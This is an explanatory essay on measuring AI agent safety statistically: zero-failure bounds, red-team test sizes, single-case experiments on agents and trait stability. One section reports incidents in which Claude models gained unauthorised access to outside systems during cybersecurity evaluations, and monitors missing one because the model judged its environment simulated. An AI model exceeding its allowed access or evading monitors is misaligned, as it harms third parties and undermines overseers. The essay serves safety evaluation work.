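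Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275-million-mile figure for a developer who aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the developer has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

For an agent, the corresponding claim might be that it deletes records in at most 1% of sessions, with a goal of 0.01%. If sessions are independent, an assessor who is 90% sure that the agent meets the goal needs 76 clean sessions. One who is 50% sure needs 296, almost the same as under the rule of three, and one who is 10% sure needs 517. No number of clean sessions can support a claim stricter than 0.01%, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. It therefore matters whether the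 90% comes from evidence, such as a software block that prevents deletions, or from a general impression that the model is careful.

Some statisticians object to building caution into the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because upper limits can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. For example, if an auditor checks for ten kinds of harm, finds none, and sets an upper limit of 1% for each, the limits add up to 10%, although the ten true rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits.

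Attempts at caution can also produce overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another, so an assessor who reuses it may get an optimistic answer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that record failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A conservative bound seems most suitable for a single decision, such as whether to deploy an agent. An operator comparing the expected costs of several options needs the full range of plausible failure rates.

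### After a change of model or conditions

A developer would probably update the software many times in the 12.5 years that a test fleet needs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Applied literally, this rule would leave no usable record for an agent whose memory changes after every session.

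Zhao and colleagues offer a less absolute rule, in which the assessor states how sure they are that the new version, or the same version in a new city, is no worse than before. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the developer's goal but has made no such statement about the new one.

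A very long clean record can increase the amount of new testing required. In the worst case allowed by the remaining 20% of doubt, the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. Each clean mile makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, but does not make it less likely that the new one is worse. An assessor who finds this result absurd probably has another belief about how much the two versions can differ, and should add it to the calculation.

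*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the new conditions their own prior. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without failures, confidence that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failures raises this to 90%. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

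Their method doesn't yet cover changes to the system itself, which are common with agents. The assessor's confidence that the car does no worse in summer can come from weather records. No similar records show how a new model will treat a client's files, so an operator would have to test the old and new models on the same tasks. That is feasible for common mistakes, but not for one the old model never made in thousands of sessions.

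### Clean results on AI safety tests

Kaur's paper applies the mathematics of zero events to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. It asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind between two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at a rate *p*, or at half that rate. A clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. The number of prompts required depends mainly on how rare the harm is:

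| What a clean result would achieve | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model at rate *p* less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems right, and it is a reason not to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

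Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure needs more care. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. But a model at that rate would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. Only for rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 is a single failure both evidence of higher risk and weaker evidence than a clean result.

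All of these figures assume independent trials, so Kaur stresses the choice of what to count as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. But one good trial can be very informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a method of attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. To measure the first percentage, a laboratory has to try the method on a model that it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur says that almost no laboratories report the result.

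The unit being counted also affects how readers should interpret published counts. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 describes harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt. Because the 4 is a count of prompts, nobody can calculate from it how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user. Even an exact count of harmful responses would cover only the kind of prompts in the test, so a test with no failures places no limit on the rate in ordinary use unless someone can show how the test prompts relate to ordinary ones.

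### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described a search for incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, the company discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

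One incident involved four runs of the same evaluation, so there were seven runs in total. The rate depends almost entirely on what the seven are divided by:

| Transcripts counted | Number | Runs with an incident | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Passed to the second stage | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| First search | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |

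The first and last rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000. Anthropic deliberately made the wider search very broad, including training environments and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Most of these transcripts probably offered little opportunity for such an incident, so they shouldn't count as successes.

A more useful rate would cover only runs with the same opportunity for an incident. In all four incidents, the model was attempting a security challenge without the usual safeguards, and the prompt told it that it had no internet access, though it did. None of the three totals is limited to such runs. The rate among them could be far higher than 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

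All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, so they count as a single case in any claim about other partners' evaluations. If those other evaluations had no internet access, their clean records don't show how Claude would have behaved with it. The counts also don't support a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely there, because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on knowledge of the conditions rather than on the 481 million.

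Incomplete detection raises all of these estimates. If a search finds a share *d* of incidents, the true rate is the observed rate divided by *d*, and the rule of three becomes 3/(*dn*). An auditor who notices only half of all deletions can conclude from 300 clean sessions that the rate is below 2%, not 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance also advises against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports, which are incomplete.

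Anthropic's first search found three of the four known incidents. It missed the fourth because a whole set of transcripts was absent, and it would have missed any other incidents in that set too, so its detection rate in general may not be 75%. The wider search found all four, but the test wasn't blind, because Anthropic already knew about them. Even if the four incidents were independent tests of the method, a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time. At that detection rate, four known incidents would suggest about eight or nine in total. Planting transcripts of simulated incidents, without telling the people who run the search, would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

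Checking a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage set aside would help much less. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 472 million and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 140,000 among the rest, by the rule of three. The better reason to expect few incidents is that the first stage looked for internet addresses, and an agent can hardly attack an outside system without leaving one in its transcript.

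The second stage is harder to judge, because a model that reads a transcript may accept the agent's account of events. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read the models' reasoning and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. If reviewers are most likely to miss the most serious cases, dividing the count by an average detection rate would still underestimate how often those cases occur.

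## Experiments on a single agent

To investigate why Cedar does something, an operator can change one thing about Cedar, change it back, and compare its behavior with and without the change. Psychologists and doctors call this a single-case design, an experiment in which one unit is measured repeatedly and serves as its own comparison. Cedar's client, tools and accumulated habits stay roughly the same throughout. A log alone can't show why Cedar acted as it did, and neither can a comparison with Ash, because any two deployments differ in many ways.

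In an experiment on a single agent, the researcher has to control the change. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes a physician-scientist's work with one agent across 306 dates. It details how the two worked together, but nobody switched a condition on and off, so it is a case study rather than an experiment.

### Reversals, staggered starts and rapid alternation

The simplest design is AB, a baseline period (A) followed by a treatment period (B). If Cedar reports 66% of its mistakes over eight weeks, and then 77% after its operator starts sending a weekly reminder of its instructions, the reminder may have caused the increase. But the client may have changed its accounting software in the same week, or the rate may already have been rising.

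Withdrawing the reminder (ABA) gives a second test, and bringing it back (ABAB) gives a third. Suppose that at each switch there is a one in five chance that something else moves the rate in the expected direction. If these coincidences are independent, the chance of one happening at every switch is 1 in 25 for two switches and 1 in 125 for three. According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, researchers should demonstrate an effect at least three times to meet professional standards. The coincidences may not be independent if the switches follow a calendar. With two weeks on and two weeks off, the monthly closing of the accounts could fall in most of the reminder periods.

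*Single-Subject Research Designs*, a textbook chapter, describes a pupil called Robbie who studied more when his teacher paid attention to his studying, less when the attention stopped, and more again when it resumed. Every measurement in the first treatment phase was higher than the highest in the first baseline. But Robbie studied more in the second baseline than in the first, probably because part of the effect outlasted the treatment.

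A researcher learns little from a reversal when the treatment's effect lasts. *Single case designs*, a chapter on speech and language therapy, points out that therapists want lasting change, so a skill that disappeared after the last session would be a failure. Withdrawing a treatment can also be unethical, for instance if it has stopped a child from injuring themselves.

A multiple-baseline design avoids withdrawal by starting the treatment at different times for different people, settings or behaviours. In one study in the textbook chapter, three schools introduced an anti-bullying programme two weeks apart, and aggression by the observed pupils fell at each school shortly after the programme started there. Another version treats one behaviour and leaves a similar one alone. *Single case designs* describes 16 people with aphasia who practised naming 100 words and did not practise another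 100. Fourteen improved significantly on the practised words and two on the others. If both sets improve, the result is ambiguous, because the treatment's effect may have spread to the second set or the treatment may have done nothing. The effect could easily spread in an agent, since a reminder to report mistakes might also make it more open about missed deadlines.

In an alternating-treatments design, the researcher switches between conditions quickly, perhaps every day. An outside event is then less likely to coincide with the switches, but the design works only for treatments that act and wear off fast. Manolov, Tanious and Onghena note in *Quantitative Techniques and Graphical Representations for Interpreting Results from Alternating Treatment Design* that the design is equivalent to what doctors call an N-of-1 trial if the researcher groups the conditions into blocks and randomises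 the order within each block. In medicine, such trials count as top-level evidence about whether a treatment works for the individual patient.

*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) reports a trial that researchers ran on themselves to see whether lack of sleep raises blood glucose. The trial had eight periods of three days. In a treatment period, the participant slept no more than four hours on one night and at least six on each of the next two, to recover. In a control period, the participant slept at least six hours every night. A sensor took about 103 glucose readings a day. Only one participant supplied enough data. For that person, the planned analysis found that short sleep raised the logarithm of blood glucose by 0.011 on average (*p* = 0.023), but when the researchers added other predictors to the model, the *p*-value rose to 0.66. Eight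 treatment days gave more than 800 readings, but there were only eight periods to compare, so the result depended heavily on the model.

### Judging the graph by eye

Single-case researchers have traditionally plotted their data and looked for a change. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs* (Lanovaz and Hranchuk, 2021), five experts judged 1,024 simulated AB graphs and agreed with one another on only 75% of them, on average.

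The best-known evidence that graphs mislead comes from an experiment that Matyas and Greenwood published in 1990. They showed people AB graphs and asked whether the treatment had worked. When the autocorrelation was 0.3, as many as 84% saw an effect where none existed. With autocorrelation, one unusual value pulls the next few in the same direction, which looks like a lasting change if it happens just after the treatment begins.

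Critics had good reasons to doubt the 84%. Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021), in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence*, list four:

- Participants couldn't say how sure they were.
- Each condition had only one graph, and the one behind the 84% happened to look like an effect even to a standard statistical test.
- Half the graphs had no effect, but only one of the five possible answers said so.
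- The equation that generated the graphs created a difference between the phases whenever there was autocorrelation, even without a treatment effect.

Bishara and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the experiment with 20 graphs per condition, 20 points per graph and payment for correct answers. Among 50 members of the public, false alarms rose from 33% without autocorrelation to 49% with an autocorrelation of 0.3. When only the answer "definitely an effect" counted as a false alarm, the rate rose from 9% to 20%. Results were very similar for 46 graduate students, nearly all of whom had taken a course that emphasised single-subject designs. The original figure was therefore much too high, but autocorrelation does increase false alarms.

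Whether it matters in practice also depends on how much autocorrelation real data have. Shadish and Sullivan (2011), in *Characteristics of single-case designs used to assess intervention effects in 2008*, collected 809 designs from 113 studies and found an average autocorrelation of −0.037. At face value, this would mean that researchers could ignore it. But half the series had 20 points or fewer, and short series make autocorrelation look too low. The bias is larger here than for a plain average because Shadish and Sullivan also fitted trends and treatment effects. By their formula, a true autocorrelation of 0.20 in a series of 20 points would appear as about −0.03. Correcting for the bias raised their average to 0.20, with large differences between designs:

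| Design | Series | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phases without a reversal, such as AB | 7 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Multiple baseline | 531 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Phases with a reversal, such as ABAB | 64 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Alternating treatments | 151 | −0.18 | −0.01 |

The correction is rough. It produced impossible values above 1 for 18 series, and the top row is based on only seven series. *Problems in the estimation of autocorrelation in brief time series* (Matyas and Greenwood, 1991) found significant autocorrelation in 42 of 182 baselines, and it was negative in 10 of those, which suggests it varies a good deal from case to case. Still, the typical multiple-baseline study seems to have about as much autocorrelation as the graphs that misled Bishara and colleagues' participants.

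Structured aids reduce false alarms. *How Many Tiers Do We Need?* describes the dual-criteria method, in which the researcher extends the baseline's average and trend into the treatment phase and counts how many points lie beyond both lines. People can judge very large effects reliably without help, but a change from 66% to 77% needs a more reliable method.

### Edgington's randomisation test

The psychologist Eugene Edgington proposed a test in the 1960s that needs no model of how one session depends on the last. It is a permutation test, but it reassigns periods of time instead of agents. For Cedar's weekly reminder, it could work like this:

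1. Divide 16 weeks into eight blocks of two weeks, and randomly choose four blocks for the reminder. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight.
2. Choose a measure of the effect before the trial begins, such as the average reporting rate in the reminder blocks minus the average in the others.
3. Run the trial and calculate this difference.
4. Leave the eight rates in the order in which they occurred, attach the labels from each of the other 69 possible schedules, and calculate the difference each time.
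5. Count the schedules that give a difference at least as large in either direction, and divide by 70.

Manolov and colleagues explain that the test moves the labels because moving the scores would destroy their autocorrelation. If the reminder has no effect, Cedar's eight rates would have been the same under every schedule, however strongly each depends on the one before. Autocorrelation therefore doesn't cause extra false alarms. It can still make a real effect harder to detect, as *Power of a randomization test* found in simulations of multiple-baseline designs.

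Suppose Cedar makes a mistake in 50 scored sessions per block and the results are these:

| Block | Monday message | Mistakes reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reminder | 78% |
| 2 | Neutral | 64% |
| 3 | Neutral | 68% |
| 4 | Reminder | 74% |
| 5 | Neutral | 62% |
| 6 | Reminder | 80% |
| 7 | Reminder | 76% |
| 8 | Neutral | 70% |

The reminder blocks average 77% and the neutral blocks 66%, a difference of 11 points. Every reminder block has a higher rate than every neutral one, so only the actual schedule and its exact opposite give a difference this large. The two-sided *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, the lowest possible with this design. If the rate in block 4 had been 66%, the difference would still be 9 points, but six schedules would match or exceed it, and the *p*-value would be 0.09.

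A test that treated all 400 sessions as independent would give a p-value of about 0.015, but the operator randomised only eight times. Liu and Zhong (2026) make the same point in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* about ride-hailing companies, which test prices by switching a whole city from one fare to another. In their example, 20,000 ride requests provide only 20 independent assignments.

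Some of the 70 schedules are unattractive, such as four reminder blocks followed by four neutral ones. The operator could rule out three blocks in a row with the same message, but this leaves only 34 schedules and a minimum *p*-value of 0.06. Randomising the order within each of four consecutive pairs leaves 16 schedules and a minimum of 0.125. An operator who wants balanced schedules needs more blocks. Six pairs would bring the minimum back to 0.03.

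With eight blocks, the test would also probably miss a moderate effect. If the reminder truly adds 11 percentage points and the rates otherwise vary only through sampling error, with 50 mistakes behind each rate, the test has about a one in three chance of reaching significance. Twelve blocks would raise this to about three in four.

A significant result is evidence that the reminder changed how often Cedar reported mistakes during these 16 weeks. The p-value of 0.03 isn't the probability that the reminder does nothing. The result also doesn't show that the effect will last into next year or that Ash would respond to the reminder. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* describes the conclusion as a tentative causal inference about the case, not about a population.

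### Carryover and washout

Carryover is an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one. For example, a reminder may remain in Cedar's recent history for several days after the neutral messages resume. A washout period gives such effects time to fade. The operator could leave the first week of each block unscored, as the sleep researchers did with their two nights of recovery.

The right block length is hard to know in advance. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off in which frequent switching keeps the conditions balanced over time, while longer blocks let earlier effects disappear. Liu and Zhong test whether a condition still matters after one period, then after two, and so on, and stop at the first test that finds no carryover. This gives a minimum for how long carryover lasts. With only eight blocks, the tests could easily miss carryover,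 so finding none would be weak evidence that one week is enough.

The washout also affects what the trial measures. An operator usually wants to know how Cedar would behave with reminders every week compared with none at all. Scores from the first days of a block reflect a mixture of the two conditions, so Liu and Zhong leave them out of this comparison. But a washout can also discard a temporary effect. In one study of people who stutter, changing how they heard their own voices sharply reduced their stuttering, which then gradually rose back towards its old level. If reminders work only for the first few days and then become routine, a trial that ignores the first week will miss most of the benefit.

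Memory makes some carryover permanent. Suppose Cedar copies the first reminder into its notes and reports 77% of its mistakes from then on. All eight blocks would average about 77%, and the trial would show no difference even though the reminder had worked. A longer washout wouldn't help, but the operator could delete any copies from the notes before every block, whichever message comes next, or restore a saved state.

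Switching repeatedly between contradictory instructions may also confuse an agent about which one applies. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested whether agents knew the current value of a fact that had changed repeatedly. With a simple retrieval memory, accuracy was 97% after six versions of the fact, 53% after 20 and 32% after 30. With the full history in view, accuracy was still 83% after 30 versions. If instructions behave like facts, an agent could probably cope with seven switches between "report every error" and "report only large errors". Daily switching for two months could confuse it, and the trial would then partly measure that confusion.

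Some changes can't be undone, such as a lesson that has already influenced hundreds of notes. The operator can introduce such a change once, on a randomly chosen date. With 20 possible dates, the smallest one-sided *p*-value is 1/20. The operator can also stagger the change across agents in a random order. Three agents have only six possible orders, but four have 24, so the smallest *p*-value with four is about 0.04. *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs* describes a version called masked visual analysis, in which people who don't know the order try to work it out from the graphs. If they get it right, the researcher calculates the probability of doing so by guessing.

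Future conditions can also affect how an agent behaves now. If Cedar can read the schedule and sees that a reminder is due on Monday, it might leave Friday's mistakes uncorrected until then. The operator should keep the schedule where Cedar can't access it.

### Scoring, and changes during the trial

Cedar has to read the reminder, so nobody can hide the condition from it. The neutral message serves as a placebo. It should arrive at the same time as the reminder and be about as long, so that a difference between the two conditions can't come merely from receiving a message on Monday.

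The scorers, whether people or language models, shouldn't know the condition. Someone should remove the Monday messages, the dates, and any passage where Cedar mentions a reminder from the transcripts, and present the sessions in random order. The auditor also needs to find Cedar's mistakes without relying on Cedar's own reports, and to search equally hard in every block.

Even with perfect scoring, the overall reporting rate can mislead if the reminder changes which mistakes Cedar makes. In the earlier example, Cedar reported 90% of 160 noticeable mistakes and 50% of 240 hidden ones, or 66% overall. If the reminder made Cedar careful enough to avoid half of the noticeable mistakes, it would report 72 of 80 noticeable mistakes and 120 of 240 hidden ones, or 60% overall. The reminder would seem to have made Cedar less open, although its tendency to report each kind of mistake hadn't changed.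 The auditor can catch this by counting the two kinds separately.

The developer may well update the model during the sixteen weeks. If the operator can't keep the old version, randomisation offers some protection. Suppose an update arrives after block 4 and would have arrived then under any schedule. If the reminder has no effect, the eight rates would still have been the same whatever the order of the messages, so the *p*-value of 0.03 remains valid. But the 11 points may be an average over two quite different agents. The operator can restrict the comparison to schedules with two reminder blocks before the update and two after. There are 36 of these, so the minimum *p*-value rises to 0.06.

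This protection is lost if the change is a response to the trial. For example, the operator may see few reports during a neutral block and rewrite Cedar's prompt. Later rates would then depend on the schedule even if the reminder had no effect.

### Repeating the trial with other agents

Researchers usually generalise from a single-case experiment by repeating it. Shadish and Sullivan found an average of 3.64 cases per study, and only 17% of studies had just one. In *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, Levin and Kratochwill (2026) summarise the requirements for credibility as "Randomization + Replication = Respectability (Almost)".

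Repeating the trial on other agents can show whether the effect is peculiar to one agent and help estimate the average effect across other deployments of the model. Suppose the reminder adds 11 points for Cedar, 4 for Birch and 3 for Ash. If all three results are statistically convincing, the effect isn't peculiar to Cedar. But the trials provide only three observations for estimating the average effect across other deployments. Their mean is 6 points, and the 95% interval, calculated as before from the agents' averages, runs from −5 to 17. Longer trials could still reveal that one agent benefits while another gets worse, which an operator would want to know and an average would hide.

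Critics often object that researchers choose their cases for convenience. Therapists study the clients who come to them, and Manolov and colleagues accept that nobody can assume the people in these experiments are a random sample. Even with random sampling, three successes out of three would be compatible with a treatment that fails in up to 63% of cases, by the same calculation as for three clean records. That limit does not apply to cases chosen for convenience, because clients who agree to a trial may be unusually organised, and researchers may be slower to publish trials that found nothing.

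Repeating an experiment in deliberately different cases can test specific doubts. If the reminder works for a shop, a law firm and a charity, its effect probably doesn't depend on the kind of client. However, this covers only the differences that someone thought to vary. Choosing cases at random is better, and firms that run agents can do this, though therapists rarely can. A company with 200 deployments has a complete list of them and can draw ten at random. The results would support a conclusion about those 200, but not about another company's agents.

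### Trials on AI agents so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reversal, alternating-treatments or N-of-1 trial on a single long-running AI agent. A few studies include some elements of these designs.

*MedEvoEval* (2026) put an AI doctor through the same 500 simulated cases four times, first without memory and then with a memory that grew over three passes. The share of cases that met its strict standard rose from 9% to 14%, 28% and 34%. The order was fixed and memory was never switched off again, so the design has no reversal. The agent was also repeating cases it had already seen. In a separate comparison on 200 new cases, the agent with a mature memory needed fewer turns and scored higher overall than the one without, which supports the view that memory helped.

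*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) applied an AB design to groups of agents, changing a message to them once, after round 30. The researchers had decided beforehand to measure the result in rounds 36 to 50, which left the agents five rounds to adjust, something like a washout.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which comes closest to the question about reminders, tested prompts meant to keep a model in character in 1,200 independent conversations of 28 turns each. This design gives far more repetition than a trial of Cedar could, and is a good way to test whether such prompts work in new, short conversations. But the conversations shared no context, so the experiment couldn't show how an agent responds after receiving the same reminder every Monday for four months, with its own notes about the earlier ones.

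## From repeated behaviour to a disposition

Ash reports about 84% of its mistakes each month, working for the same client with the same instructions and similar invoices. The steady rate may come from a disposition to admit errors that Ash would take to any job, or from a situation that never changes. A longer log of the same work would fit both explanations equally well. Psychologists debated the same problem in studying people throughout the 1970s and early 1980s.

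### The dispute over personality traits

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave children chances to be dishonest. Knowing whether a child would cheat on a test barely helped predict whether the same child would steal money, according to Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, a textbook chapter. Theodore Newcomb found similar inconsistency at a summer camp, where he collected daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel (2004) recalls in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that this result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

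Mischel had reviewed decades of such findings in a 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*. He argued that psychologists were wrong to expect people to keep the same rank in every situation, for example to expect the most conscientious pupil in class to be the most conscientious at home too. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the book's best-known claim, that a trait measured by questionnaire nearly always correlates at only 0.20 to 0.30 with behaviour measured in some other way.

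The most widely accepted reply came from Seymour Epstein in 1979. Any single act depends partly on mood, luck and circumstances, so it is a poor measure of a person. Epstein found that averages of people's responses became more reliable as he included more occasions.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this with 42 students who wore alarm watches for six weeks. When the alarm went off, at two random times a day, the students recorded their feelings and what they were doing, producing 3,512 reports in total. Single reports were seldom very consistent, but students' averages were, with correlations over three weeks of 0.79 for positive mood and 0.81 for negative mood.

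Diener and Larsen use "stability" for sameness over time and "consistency" for sameness across situations, and they point out that real data always mix the two. So they also compared students' moods when alone and with others, and at work and at leisure. Without that comparison, the figures of 0.79 and 0.81 might have reflected each student having the same courses and housemates for six weeks.

### What averaging can do

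The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of averaging. If single occasions correlate at *r*, averages of *k* occasions correlate at

*rₖ* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With Newcomb's *r* of 0.14 and 21 situations, this is 2.94/3.80, or 0.77. A boy's behaviour in one situation was nearly useless for predicting his behaviour in another, but his average over the 21 situations would have been a good guide to his average over another 21 similar ones. Epstein and Mischel could therefore both be right about the data.

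The formula assumes every pair of occasions is equally alike. This assumption fails if all the observed occasions come from one situation and the prediction is about another. Suppose 14% of the variance in error reporting comes from agents' general tendencies, 36% from tendencies that each agent shows only in a particular situation, and 50% from variation between sessions. Two sessions of one agent then correlate at 0.50 in the same situation and at 0.14 in different ones. The next table gives the correlation between an average of several sessions and the agent's long-run rate, either in the situation where the auditor observed it or in a new one.

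| Sessions averaged | All from one situation, to predict that situation | All from one situation, to predict a new one | Each from a different situation, to predict a new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

A hundred sessions of one kind of work predict an agent's behaviour in that work almost perfectly, but they predict its behaviour in other work less well than ten sessions, each of a different kind. Averaging removes the variation between sessions but not the tendency specific to that situation, which every session shares.

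These correlations compare agents with one another, so an auditor with only Ash's log can't calculate them, but the same limit applies to Ash. For the claim that Ash reports its mistakes whatever the job, the auditor has to count kinds of situation rather than invoices, and a year of routine invoices for one client may contain only one or two kinds. With a log of only one kind, the auditor can't estimate how much Ash's rate of reporting mistakes varies between situations.

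### If–then patterns

Epstein's method treats differences between situations as noise. Mischel thought they were part of what makes a person distinctive. In a study of college students, he and Philip Peake found that conscientious behaviour varied a great deal between types of situation but was stable within each type. The students' impressions of their own consistency depended on their stability within each type and had no relation to how much they varied between types. An auditor who reads a year of Ash's invoices could easily make the same mistake and infer from honest invoicing that Ash is honest in general.

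Mischel and his colleagues later observed children at a summer camp for many hours. Some children were unusually aggressive when other children approached them in a friendly way but less aggressive than most when an adult told them off. Others showed the opposite pattern. Children with opposite patterns could be equally aggressive overall. The patterns tended to persist over the weeks, and Mischel describes them as "if … then …" relationships.

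An if–then description suits the earlier example in which Ash, Birch and Cedar have different totals but all report 90% of noticeable mistakes and 50% of hidden ones. An auditor who knew what share of a new client's mistakes would be hidden could use this shared pattern to predict the overall reporting rate for that client.

Funder has two reservations about if–then patterns. The first is that they are harder to measure than averages, because they are what remains after subtracting each person's general level. In one study he cites, general levels had a stability of about 0.80 and individual patterns only about 0.30. The second is that very narrow traits explain little. Saying that someone is dominant in business meetings because they tend to be dominant in business meetings adds almost nothing, whereas a broader trait leads to new predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For an agent,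 "reports mistakes that the client would notice" seems about the right breadth, because an auditor can test it on payroll or tax returns.

By 2009, Funder considered the original debate long over. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are about as large as the effects of situations in some of social psychology's most famous experiments, and personality measures predict important outcomes in people's lives. Mischel himself came to think it futile to set person against situation, since behaviour depends on how the two combine.

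### Repeatability in animals

Biologists ask the same question about animals. They measure each animal's behaviour at least twice and calculate the behaviour's repeatability, another name for the intraclass correlation.

One meta-analysis combined 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species. The average was 0.37, so almost two thirds of the variation was within individual animals. Aggression and habitat choice were among the more repeatable behaviours, and mate preferences were among the least. Repeatability was higher when measurements were less than a year apart, although this became clear only after the researchers left out two very large studies.

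Measuring each animal more often did not raise repeatability. This is consistent with Epstein's results, which concern averages, because repeatability describes single observations. With a repeatability of 0.37, averages of ten observations would correlate at 0.85.

The meta-analysis also found higher repeatability in the wild than in the laboratory, although conditions in the wild presumably vary more. This is possibly because a wild animal often keeps the same territory and neighbours, so an apparent difference between two animals is partly a difference between their surroundings. An auditor who compares Ash with Cedar has the same problem, because each has only worked for its own client. Giving both agents the same set of books would remove the difference in clients.

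*Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* separates the individual from the situation more directly. The study followed 34 males over several years and estimated how much of the variation in each behaviour was associated with the individual, the year and the social context. For aggression, the individual accounted for 14% and the social context for 27%. For retreating from another elephant, the figures were 1% and 50%. The year accounted for at most 4% of the variation in either behaviour. A bull that retreated every time might therefore have been in the same kind of company on each occasion.

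A behaviour can be predictable even when its repeatability is low. If every deployment of a model reported exactly 90% of noticeable mistakes, the deployments wouldn't differ, so repeatability would be zero. The model would still have a strong disposition to report mistakes, and you could predict the other deployments' behaviour very well from one.

### Group statistics and individuals

The relationship between two measures can also differ between a group and its members. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

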